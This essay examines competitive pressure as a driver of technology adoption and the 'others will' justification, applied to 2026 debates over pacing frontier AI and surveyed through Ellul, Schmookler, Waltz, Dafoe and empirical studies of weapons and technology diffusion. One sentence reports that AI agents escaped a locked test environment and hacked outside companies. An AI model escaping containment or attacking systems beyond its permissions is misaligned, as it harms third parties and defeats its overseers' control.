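# Competition as a cause of technology adoption, and the argument "if we don't, others will"

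## The mechanism and the argument in brief

Competition is one of the standard explanations for the spread of new technologies. Firms compete on costs and sales, states compete on military and economic strength, and those that use a less effective method risk losing to rivals that use a better one. Each therefore has a reason to adopt methods it would refuse without competition, and all of them can end up with a result that none wanted. People who build dangerous things often use this reasoning to defend their work, arguing that "if we don't, others will". Companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example.

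On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of them competitors, had endorsed it, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei was not offering to slow down far alone, though. The one step that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promises whatever rivals do is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on speed depend on agreement across the industry and, beyond that, between governments. If American companies slow by more than they are ahead of China, Amodei warns, Chinese projects will overtake them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatories from AI companies, contains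 the same worry: each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow on its own. (Pacing was the word in 2026 for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress without stopping it.)

### Two claims that need different evidence

Statements like these combine a causal claim with a justification. The causal claim is that competition makes actors adopt the more effective technique. A historian or an economist can check this without judging whether the result is good. The justification, called the "others will" argument here, is that we may or should build a technology because others will build it.

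The causal claim is easily mistaken for a justification. Suppose competition pushes every shipping firm towards a cheaper, dirtier fuel. That explains why a given firm burns the fuel, but doesn't settle whether it may. The July signatories flatly assert that competitive pressure exists, but they conclude that the US government should support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, commented that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so the rivals must coordinate.

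The "others will" argument can also hold when nothing forces anyone to act. When Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, they had no market position to lose, so competition cannot have compelled them. The reason Amodei gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and that a careful company among them could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. Competitive pressure came later, with customers, investors and plans for a public offering.

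A company that says it may build a technology is usually claiming that staying out would change nothing. To claim that it should build the technology, the company has to show that taking part makes the outcome better, which is harder. One complication, which Amodei concedes, is that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also does not want to lose to China, but recommends pausing first and trying very hard for an international deal. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the deal fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation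 changes what is profitable and therefore what companies build. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. That stake does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent evidence about the rivals.

### Ellul on technique and automatism

The causal claim is much older than AI. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, gave it one of its fullest statements in *La Technique* (1954), translated in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* points out that the English title is misleading, because it suggests a book about machines. By *technique* Ellul meant "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in everything that people do. A technique is thus any method that people choose by reasoning about its effectiveness.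 *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul, similarly defines it as the rational methodology for reaching an organisation's goals as efficiently as the available technology and social organisation allow. An assembly line is a technique, and so is a standardised school test. At an AI company, techniques include a training algorithm, the practice of having models write most of the code, and a shorter period of testing before release. Ellul's critics have long argued over whether all these methods form a single "totality". The argument about competition doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires individual "techniques", a plural that Ellul also uses, as in farming or steelmaking.

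Ellul uses the term *automatism of technical choice* to mean that once people can measure that one method outperforms another, they adopt the better method without anyone really deciding to. Critics have called this fatalism, and some of his sentences can be read that way. Read strongly, automatism means that nobody can choose otherwise. A weaker reading is that people can refuse the better method but will be at a disadvantage if they do. Ellul� says this in *The Technological Society*, where a person who refuses to live by technical norms is under no absolute obligation to accept them but will be in "an inferior position" whenever competition arises. The weaker reading is more useful for judging a real case, because an outsider can try to estimate how much a refuser would lose. It also makes competition central, unlike Ellul's claim elsewhere that the mere technical possibility of automation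 was enough to set industry and the military on the way to it. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on whether there are competitors.

### The terms of the argument

*Competitive comparison* is the process behind the causal claim. Customers, investors or enemies compare rivals' results, and rivals using the less effective method either drop it or lose. What counts as effective depends on which results people compare. If buyers look only at capability and price, a method that improves both will spread even if it makes a serious accident more likely.

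The standard by which companies are judged can change, however. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by punctuality and by how long it has been since the last crash. Amodei describes a small case of this in hiring. Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of their own firm, so it deserves some skepticism, but the logic is sound that competition can also spread caution if people judge companies by it.

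*Forced adoption* means taking up a technique, whether or not the adopter wants it, because the adopter would otherwise lose its position or fail to survive. Plenty of adoption is not forced. Ellul says that people in eighteenth-century England developed new techniques in farming and industry because they were profitable. The British government, by contrast, took up technique comparatively late, and Ellul credits competition with Napoleon's empire for the change. It is not obvious whether AI companies are forced in this sense. Berkowitz suggests that they may be choosing between historic riches and slightly less historic riches, and if that is all a firm stands to lose, its adoption is not forced.

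*Unilateral restraint* is holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same. For example, OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But pausing after an accident is a much smaller step than deliberately falling a year behind. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, treating unilateral restraint as a test of their sincerity.

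How much an actor can slow down without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is of the next competitor. A *frontier developer* is a company training AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Countries can have leads too, and Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in one of 12 to 24 months over China. If the follower keeps moving at the leader's former pace, a leader that is 12 months ahead and stops completely will be level with the follower after a year. If it works at half speed for that year instead, it will still be six months ahead.

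Real followers are less regular than the simple sum assumes. Anthropic says "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, have helped Chinese projects stay close. A follower that relies on copying would slow down somewhat when the leader did, so the sum probably overstates how much of its lead the leader would lose through restraint. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a more basic difficulty by asking which capabilities the lead is in, by how much and for how long. A country could be a year ahead in models but behind in manufacturing or energy, and a single number of months would not show that.

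A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise. The "others will" argument always contains one, often a vague one. "Someone else would have built it" may mean the same system in the same month, a more dangerous system, or much the same system two years later. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. On that view, a company that brought the technology forward by two years would have done real harm, even if someone else would eventually have built it.

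### Who is asking

A firm, a government and an individual engineer can each say "if we don't, others will", and it can be true for one and false for another.

In theory a firm can slow its own models at any time, as ABC News notes, but it cannot bind its competitors, and Amodei expects some agreements between companies to be legally difficult without government support. A government can put the same limit on every company in its territory, so "our competitors will build it" is a poor excuse from a legislature that could stop those competitors too. Against foreign rivals, a government's position is much more like a firm's, because no authority above both countries can enforce a limit. So much of the dispute is about the length of the American lead. Amodei's plan uses the lead as time to slow down. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer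 than the lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary anyway.

Forced adoption hardly applies to an engineer. Someone who can train frontier models can probably find other work, so leaving would mean losing pay or standing, but rarely a livelihood. The engineer's version of the argument rests on *replaceability*, the condition in which someone else would do the same thing if the actor did not. If the engineer leaves, the company will hire someone else. That may well be true, but hiring a replacement does not undo everything an employee can do. Shortly before the September endorsements, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat from AI, and the employees who signed the July statement put pressure on their government without resigning.

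A person can therefore consistently believe that a government should let its companies carry on for now, that one of those companies should slow down, and that a particular engineer there should quit.

### The questions in order

Someone who has to judge the argument in a real case can put six questions to it.

1. Does rivalry force adoption here? If refusing would cost only some profit, the actor is making a choice and has to defend it as one.
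2. Will others really do it? "Others" has to mean particular rivals with the money, the skills and the intention, and it needs a rough date. If nobody fits, the argument stops here.
3. What does our taking part change? A new participant may make a technology safer and also bring it sooner, and the two effects need separate estimates.
4. Does being replaceable excuse us? Even where the outcome would be the same either way, it does not follow at once that the person who brings it about is in the clear.
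5. Which game are the rivals playing? Axios calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side would rather hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too.
6. Can a conditional agreement change it? A rival who would never hold back alone may still accept a *conditional commitment*, a binding promise to hold back that applies only if named others hold back as well.

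## Why a rival's better technique must be matched

A company that says competition leaves it no choice is relying on a theory that several writers developed long before large AI models existed. These writers agree that people adopt methods they dislike, but disagree about how much of the pressure comes from rivals and how much from people's own admiration for whatever gets the best results.

### Cheap goods and warring machines

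Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the bourgeoisie, the class that owns the factories, compels all nations "on pain of extinction" to adopt its methods of production. They call its cheap goods the "heavy artillery" that defeats even nations with a stubborn hatred of foreigners. No invasion is needed, because the people of a country that keeps its handlooms will buy cheaper foreign cloth until its weavers have no work. The country can then build mills or do without a textile industry. The short passage doesn't explain why a government couldn't keep the foreign cloth out. But it does contain the main idea, that a nation may adopt a method it detests because of what happens to nations without it. Marx later applied this idea to individual factory owners.

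In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He suggested, not very seriously, that machines evolve as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, and so come to depend on them. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. In the letter, machines spread because their owners want them, and rivalry between people plays no part.

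Butler added the rivalry nine years later in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a remote country that has destroyed its machines. Its people acted on a treatise whose author says that machines cannot fight each other and so have got people to fight for them. The author adds that anyone who neglects to improve their machines falls behind in the competition and may die as a result. Without the joke about machines having aims, this is a fair description of forced adoption. Owners compete, and the machines that help them win multiply. Butler attributes a similar view to people who would happily accept rule by the machines. They expect the machines to "war eternally" among themselves and to need people to conduct the struggle, so they conclude that people will be well looked after as long as they stay useful. The treatise's author rejects this argument.

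The novel also illustrates the mechanism. Erewhon banned machines only after a long civil war between machinists and anti-machinists. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more, and they could not have won otherwise.

### What rivalry does in Ellul's theory

Ellul's chapters on modern technique give several explanations for why techniques are adopted without clearly separating them, and only some involve rivals. The one he calls the automatism of technical choice is based on measurement. Ellul says that choosing between two techniques is like asking which is larger, 3 or 4. Once people have calculated the results, preference plays no part, and the person who seems to be choosing is only "a device for recording effects and results". In this account, surgeons perform a new operation once they are able to.

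In Ellul's argument, people adopt the better method because they share a belief that they should, not because of a competitor. His evidence is the anger directed at anyone who questions this belief, such as a union leader who called productivity a social scourge during a recession. He writes that people will question anything, God first of all, except technical progress. One problem with comparing methods to the numbers 3 and 4 is that nobody can say which method is most effective before deciding what it is for.

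Ellul also gives a counterexample without treating it as one. He says capitalist firms often buy the patents on new machines and never use them. In 1933 buyers acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. Ellul concludes that capitalism obstructs the automatism of technique and that the automatism will eventually crush it. Capitalism has since outlived the Soviet Union. A simpler explanation is that a firm that owns the patent on a better machine, or has bought up the factory that uses it, no longer faces a competitor who will use it. These owners could therefore refuse the better method, even though they lived in the same efficiency-worshipping society as everyone else.

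Rivals do come into the second part of Ellul's account, which deals with what happens when a technical method meets a non-technical one. He argues that people can keep their traditional, personal or moral ways of doing things and lose to a power they cannot resist, or they can accept the technique and win, but only by giving up their freedom to choose. For example, he credits military technique with enabling Germany to hold out for three years against enemies about five times as strong, and he thinks that only propaganda can answer propaganda. In a foreword to the English translation, the sociologist Robert Merton applied the same reasoning to governments, arguing that as dictatorships gain power by using technique without scruple, democracies must use some version of it too or fall behind.

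"Cannot resist" is too strong even for Ellul's own cases. He thought American political technique was much inferior to Lenin's, and said the United States made up for the difference by spending enormous resources. So a rich enough actor can match a rival's results without matching its methods, as long as it can afford the expense.

Ellul gives a further explanation, which he calls self-augmentation, in which techniques lead to more techniques. His two laws are that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and that it tends to grow geometrically because each new technique can combine with the existing ones. Doubling the number of techniques from ten to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. People install units that flush kitchen waste down the sink to make housework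 easier. The waste pollutes the rivers, and someone then has to find a way to put oxygen back into the water, even though no rival forces them to.

The best evidence for self-augmentation is simultaneous discovery. Ellul says that by 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached almost the same point in atomic research, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on any one of them. However, he concedes that war greatly accelerated the work and turned it towards a bomb, and that a state with no interest in war would not have spent so much on it. He thinks all atomic research, including work on peaceful uses, would have stopped without the state's support. Earlier discoveries had made a bomb possible by then, and the war brought the money and urgency to build it.

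Ellul discusses war and commerce most directly when he asks why technique has spread to countries where nothing had prepared the way for it. He calls them the historical reasons, "more or less superficial, though true", and looks for a profound reason in the nature of technique itself. But the role he describes for war is hardly superficial. Colonised peoples adopted their conquerors' machines partly out of admiration, but also because those machines had defeated them and might help to free them, so the adoption was largely forced.

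His commercial examples are more varied. In 1945 the Americans sent tons of military rations to Bulgarians, who didn't want the unfamiliar butter substitutes but gave in because there was so much of them. French ports that could not take large oil tankers had to bring the oil ashore in small boats, which added about three dollars to the cost of each ton. France therefore built a harbour to the international standard at Lavéra. It did so to accommodate other countries' ships rather than to beat a rival, and that need can make refusing a technique as expensive as competition does.

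*Technique and Control* finds that Ellul tends to play down the role of businesses and governments in favour of technique's internal logic. It gives the computer as an example of government influence, since the Allies' need for accurate artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the machine's early development.

Ellul gives rivalry too little weight. The prestige of efficiency explains why enthusiasts adopt a technique, but not why adoption continues once the enthusiasm fades. Only a penalty for refusing can explain why people who dislike a technique adopt it too. The difference matters for the "others will" argument, since an engineer who builds a system because it is brilliant and possible may feel only the attraction Ellul describes, not pressure from rivals.

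### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler uses rivalry to explain why ten thousand years of civilisation haven't made life steadily better. The early civilisations brought slavery, rigid ranks and bloodier wars, and later advances have brought both benefits and harms. This is puzzling because common sense suggests that cultures improve as cuisines do, with people trying things, keeping what they like and borrowing from their neighbours. Schmookler doesn't think people foolishly chose these outcomes, so he looks for something that overrides their choices.

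Schmookler traces this pressure to the invention of farming. Bands of hunter-gatherers had to stay small because they lived on what nature provided. Farming removed that limit, so societies could grow indefinitely. As they grew, they ran into one another, and no authority stood over them to settle who would get what. Power, which Schmookler defines as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another, began to matter a great deal when two societies wanted the same land.

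In the parable, several tribes live within reach of one another. If all choose peace, all may live in peace. But suppose one wants to expand. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and settles their land. It conquers a second tribe but spares the survivors, who must serve it and live as it requires. A third tribe flees to a poor and inaccessible place, and its old homeland becomes part of the growing empire. A fourth stays to defend itself. To succeed, it must match the aggressor's strength, and if that strength comes from better weapons or tighter organisation, the defenders must reorganise themselves in a similar way.

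Destruction, absorption, flight and imitation affect people very differently, but all four spread the ways of power. The aggressor gains land or subjects through the first three, while a peaceful tribe that imitates the aggressor survives by giving up its old way of life. Schmookler compares power to a contaminant that gradually spreads through the whole system once a single member has introduced it.

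The parable depends on the fact that any one tribe can force the struggle on all the others, but no tribe can end it alone. The tribes can therefore end up armed even if each is very likely to stay peaceful. If each of twenty tribes independently has a 95 per cent chance of staying peaceful for a generation, all twenty will stay peaceful only about 36 per cent of the time, and for two generations in a row only about 13 per cent of the time.

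Schmookler qualifies the parable. He says that selection for power neither favors nor opposes human welfare as such. A society that feeds its people and keeps order is usually stronger for it. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them. The process is also slow, and weaker societies may survive next to stronger ones for centuries.

Two of the four outcomes are also less certain than the parable suggests. Conquest does not always transform the conquered. Schmookler points out that Soviet domination of eastern Europe and the earlier wars among Europe's industrial powers changed the losers' cultures only to a limited extent. The change is likely to be greatest when the winner won because of a major cultural difference that affects power. Flight preserves a weaker way of life, but Schmookler thinks it does so only temporarily, because stronger societies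 improve their transport and find uses for land that nobody wanted before.

Imitation is the outcome that matters most for the "others will" argument, and Schmookler probably overstates the need for it. A tribe on a mountain may hold off a much stronger neighbour with walls and a few archers, without coming to resemble that neighbour at all. A defender has to copy less when defence takes fewer resources.

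The parable is suggestive evidence at best. Schmookler argues that the main trends in the history of civilisation have increased societies' competitive power. He admits this doesn't prove that selection for power caused those trends, because many of the same changes also help a society in ways unrelated to competition, as iron does by making better ploughs as well as better swords.

### Being beaten and expecting to be beaten

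Competition can spread a technique by removing those who lack it, or by frightening them into adopting it before that happens. Schmookler illustrates the first with a species of moth in industrial Britain. When coal dust darkened everything the moths settled on, predators spotted the white ones more easily, and over generations the species darkened without any moth deciding to change. Schmookler says moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves instead of waiting for accident to do it. Societies likewise look for ways to change when they see a stronger rival.

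Selection by elimination is slow, but it works even if nobody understands why the winners win. It requires losers, so an observer can check for it by looking for armies that were beaten and firms that closed. Adoption in anticipation can happen within months and without any losers, but it depends on a forecast that can be wrong.

Suppose a firm values its survival at 100 and counts using some distasteful method as a loss of 20. It thinks its chance of surviving is 90 per cent with the method and 60 per cent without it. The expected gain of 30 outweighs the loss of 20, so the firm adopts the method. If its rivals are weaker than it believes, and its real chance without the method is 85 per cent, the gain is only 5, and the firm has done something it disliked for very little. Two firms can push each other into this mistake, since each will see the other's adoption as proof that it was right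 to worry.

Most claims about AI rivals are of this kind, since a frontier developer can speed up before it fails. These claims are harder to check than claims about past defeats, but they also leave more room for an agreement. If a developer is adopting something because of what it expects its rivals to do, reliable news that they will hold back can change its decision.

Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, thought that states match their rivals mostly because they anticipate the danger of falling behind. He argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no government above them and must look after themselves. States that do this poorly do not prosper and expose themselves to danger. In his account, rival states therefore copy the military innovations of the most capable country, until their weapons and even their strategies look much alike,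 and few states have to disappear for this to happen. Waltz thought the same pressure shaped how states behave. The Bolsheviks, for example, at first flouted the conventions of diplomacy but were observing them within a few years.

Waltz and Schmookler describe nearly the same pressure, but Waltz uses it to explain why states in the same position come to behave alike, while Schmookler tries to explain the direction of ten thousand years of history. Waltz's claim is narrower and easier to defend, and it is enough for the "others will" argument, which is about what particular rivals will do in the next few years.

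The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, writing about technology in the same year as Waltz, treated competition as one pressure among several. Companies and countries compete for profit, power, security and prestige, and this makes a new technique spread quickly once somebody has it. But population growth, the exhaustion of natural resources and the hope of a better life also push people towards new techniques. A hospital with no competitors, for example, would still want a better scanner. On Jonas's view, ending rivalry would slow the spread of technology without stopping it.

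### Doubts about autonomous technology

If technology had a momentum of its own, agreements between rivals would achieve little. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined that idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took Ellul seriously but did not accept it. Much of what looks like autonomy is drift, in which people make many separate decisions and nobody considers where they lead together. Some of the rest is what Winner called reverse adaptation, where an organisation builds up a large technical capacity and then adjusts its goals to suit it.

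Winner points out that large technical organisations often influence the conditions they say they are responding to. They can control their markets, pressure their regulators, look for missions that fit their equipment, and find or invent a crisis that justifies expansion. This matters when judging a claim about rivals, because a dangerous competitor is a convenient reason to expand, though the competitor may also be real.

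The belief that a technology is unavoidable has political effects whether or not it is true. If everybody accepts that the technology will come regardless, voters have nothing left to decide. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of these political implications, and says that scholars have only recently returned to them and to how people come to hold the belief.

### Whether this is only Darwinism by analogy

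Butler and Schmookler openly borrowed from Darwin, but *Introduction*, an overview of varieties of evolutionary theory, describes several ways in which societies differ from species. Human groups compete directly and adopt one another's practices, which, according to the overview, has no counterpart in biology. Biologists might dispute this, since bacteria exchange genes. Societies have also changed their environments as well as adapting to them. Finally, Darwin could treat the causes of variation as random, while a theory of society has to explain them.

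These differences barely weaken the claim about forced adoption, because it doesn't depend on genes or random mutation. It requires only that rivals use different methods, that some methods produce better results, and that the losers either copy the winners or fail. Because rivals can copy each other, the process is faster than natural selection. Adoption in anticipation depends on foresight, so it is not Darwinian at all.

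In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg raises a more serious objection. He grants that Darwinian principles probably apply to human culture at some level of abstraction, and for the sake of argument he even assumes that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation. He still concludes that the assumption rarely helps. A biologist who studies animal behaviour can usually look to a short list of pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting good mates. Far more pressures act on a social practice, researchers can seldom run experiments to separate them, and the resulting explanation is usually one that historians had already thought of.

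Bagg's objection is a good one against sweeping versions of the theory. Almost any custom that has survived can be given a story about how it made its people strong, so such a story doesn't explain why the custom survived. The objection is weaker against a claim about a specific pressure. Bagg describes the market as a particularly well-understood pressure, though he finds that even there an evolutionary hypothesis tends to be either plausible or new, but not both. To judge an excuse, we only need the hypothesis to be plausible. Someone who says that competition forced a decision should be able to say which rival it was, what result people were comparing, and what the loser would have lost. Research in the Darwinian tradition has also become more specific. *How competition drove social complexity*, for example, argues that competition between cultural groups, above all war, produced the traits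 that hold large states together.

### Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to turn this tradition into a theory with stated limits. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as an insult to dismiss a claim without examining it. Dafoe thought the term was more useful as a name for a family of claims that give technology a larger role in events than critics of determinism allow.

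Some claims in the family are about autonomy, meaning how far technology develops outside anyone's control, while others are about social shaping, meaning how much technology changes the society that uses it. Someone can accept one kind and reject the other. Governments built the atomic bomb deliberately, for example, but it still transformed relations between them. Much also depends on what "technology" means. If it covers organisation as well as machines, as Ellul's "technique" does, then "technology shapes society" is partly true by definition, because a society's organisation is part of what the society is.

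Constructivists hold that social groups shape technologies through their own interests and interpretations. Dafoe's main contribution to their debate with determinists is the argument that both can be right under different conditions, most prominently at different scales of analysis. At a small scale, the adoption of a new rifle depends on ministers, budgets and quarrelling generals, and it could easily have gone another way. At a larger scale these disputes hardly matter, since no great power still armed its infantry with muskets by 1914.

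A technique can be practically certain to spread within fifty years while the choices of a few organisations determine whether it arrives in three years or in six. People who argue that "others will" often treat good evidence that a technique will eventually spread as evidence that their own delay would change nothing.

Dafoe proposes a mechanism called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition constrains sociotechnical systems (machines together with the people and institutions that use them) to evolve along fairly predictable paths. Societies can try many arrangements, but those that fall too far behind in wealth or military strength struggle to keep them. Dafoe treats this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which some process selects among possible systems. Constructivist theories can also be special cases, with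 different selection processes. For any actual technology, one therefore has to find out which process is at work, because a firm can refuse the technology and survive if the selection is mostly by fashion or professional pride.

### Five conditions for forced adoption

Together, these theories imply five conditions. None of the writers lists them, but each condition supports at least one of their arguments, and the case for forced adoption is weaker where one is missing.

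For competition to spread a better technique, people must be able to compare the rivals' results. Battles and prices make this easy. Where comparison is hard, a worse method can last a long time alongside a better one because nobody can tell which is better. Some qualities are also easier to compare than others. AI companies publish scores on shared tests of capability when they release a model, but there is no equally simple score for how safe the model is.

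For competition to force adoption, losing must hurt the actor enough to outweigh whatever it dislikes about the technique. The harm from refusing is usually a matter of degree, though Ellul writes as if refusal were always a matter of life or death. Asking what the actor would still have a year after refusing can help in judging that harm. A tribe that refuses to arm may have nothing left, while a large firm that refuses a new technique may have somewhat lower profits.

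Competition can make the losing side adopt a technique only if that side is able to copy it. If it can't, competition may still ruin it. Ellul says that a country has to be wealthy to exploit techniques fully, and that a shortage of means and raw materials held the Soviet Union back in atomic research. Where copying is easy, the leader's advantage is brief. Soon every rival has taken on the burdens of the new method and none is ahead because of it, so they can all end up with a result that nobody wanted.

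People are forced to match a rival's better technique only if they have no acceptable way out. In the Roman Empire, Ellul says, a man could withdraw and live as a hermit, and the law could not stop him even if he was avoiding military service. Schmookler's third tribe had a way out too, though a poor one. People can also lose a way out they once had, when a technique they adopted freely becomes one they cannot give up. The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* says that suddenly ending steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food, because machines had allowed the population to grow.

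Finally, there must be no common authority that can hold all the rivals back. Schmookler thinks that only government can restrain power for the sake of other values, but admits that governments have often ruled by raw power themselves. In *Erewhon* the ban on machines lasts for centuries, but under unusual conditions. The anti-machinists had wiped out their opponents at home, and the country was hidden behind mountains, with no neighbour nearby to exploit its weakness.

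## Testing the mechanism between states

Useful inventions spread whether or not anyone is under threat, so the spread of iron weapons, and later guns, to most armies doesn't show that rivalry forced them to adopt either. A proper test compares societies under more pressure with those under less. If rivalry is responsible, adoption should speed up when rivalry intensifies, slow down when it lapses, and depend more on a society's rivals than on its own character. Societies that refuse a better technique while rivals can reach them should also suffer for it.

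### Ten thousand years of weapons

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, traced military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres square, and recorded which society held each area at the turn of every century, which gave them 373 societies. They then checked which of 46 military technologies each society used on a significant scale. These technologies included metals, weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined the results into a single score for each society.

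They then looked for what best predicted an area's score a century later. The strongest predictor by far was the area's existing score, since societies mostly keep the weapons they have. Scores also tended to be higher where iron and cavalry had already arrived, near the Silk Routes across Eurasia, where societies with related languages were already well armed, and when the world's population was larger. Farm productivity had a weaker effect that did not hold in every check.

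A state's population, its territory, and the sophistication of its government, infrastructure and money made no detectable difference. Societies in Arabia, for example, were fairly small in the early first millennium, but around 300 CE they took up much of the military technology found elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade drew them closer to the Persian and Roman empires.

This pattern partly supports selection by war. If adoption depended mainly on a society's own qualities, large and well-run states should have pulled ahead, but they didn't. The effect of iron and cavalry also fits the idea that societies adopt technology in response to threats. Mounted archers from the steppe endangered the farming societies to the south, which responded with better armour, crossbows and walls, and their own cavalry.

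But the Silk Routes carried merchants and craftsmen as well as armies, so people living near them were exposed to more new ideas as well as more threats. Turchin and colleagues had no direct measure of warfare that could separate the two. They also found that being close to well-armed areas did not alone predict a higher score, which counts against a theory in which people arm because of their neighbours. The effect of world population could have a peaceful cause, since more people means more inventors. And because world population is the same for every area in a given century, it can't explain why one area armed before another.

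The score also rises by the same amount whether a society copies a weapon or is conquered by people who bring it, so it can't distinguish imitation from conquest. And because the data come in steps of a century, a society that refused cavalry for sixty years could look the same as one that adopted it at once.

### Two centuries of rising and falling pressure

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad statistically analyzed the adoption of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They observe that new technology usually hurts somebody with influence. Established industries lobby against it, and workers fear for their jobs. Overriding these groups hurts a government politically, and Milner and Solstad argue that governments are more willing to accept this when they fear attack or coercion from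 abroad.

They expected this fear to be greater when power is spread more evenly among states. To measure the spread, they gave each state a share *s* of the world's power resources, which is the average of its shares of total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

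This measure equals 0 when all states have equal resources and 1 when one state has them all. If one of four states has 70 per cent of the resources and the others have 10 per cent each, it is 0.6. The actual value ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

Their model shows why adoption should be more attractive among closely matched rivals. Suppose a state could end up in a dispute with any of a range of opponents, whose strengths are spread evenly from −10 to 10. If the state adopts a technology that adds one point to its own strength, it overtakes 5 per cent of them. If their strengths run only from −2 to 2, it overtakes 25 per cent of them with the same gain.

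The data fit this prediction. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average (0.24 instead of 0.28), use of a new technology per person grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. Over ten years, that adds up to about 72 per cent instead of 52. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The effect was about a fifth larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are little help against a foreign threat.

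External pressure therefore varies over time, so a claim that rivalry forces adoption should specify the period as well as the rival. The result is much weaker evidence about any particular decision. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, but even with several other factors added, the model accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation among individual countries and technologies. There is also only one world history to study, with few large swings in it. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that adoption might also rise partly because technology is easier to get when many states are powerful, since those states find it harder to collude in keeping it from everyone else.

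They use Sweden's railways to illustrate the pressure. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out, parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known for some time that railways could move troops, so the war made building them more urgent without adding new information about their use.

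The Swedish case is better evidence about the effect of fear than about the effect of the index. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Sweden also kept its independence despite going without a state railway for a generation.

### Japan with and without rivals

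Japan comes closest to an experiment, because its rivalries stopped for two centuries and then started again. In the sixteenth century its lords fought a long series of civil wars. Portuguese matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, arrived in about 1543, and Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 per cent of its troops carried firearms. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 until 1868.

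*Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularised the story of Japan's retreat from firearms. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had proved superior to the sword by 1575, but the Japanese abandoned them after 1637 for over 200 years. Perrin took this as evidence that people can give up a weapon they have already adopted, and even that they can live prosperous and civilised lives without economic growth. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but did not think it proved the claim about growth.

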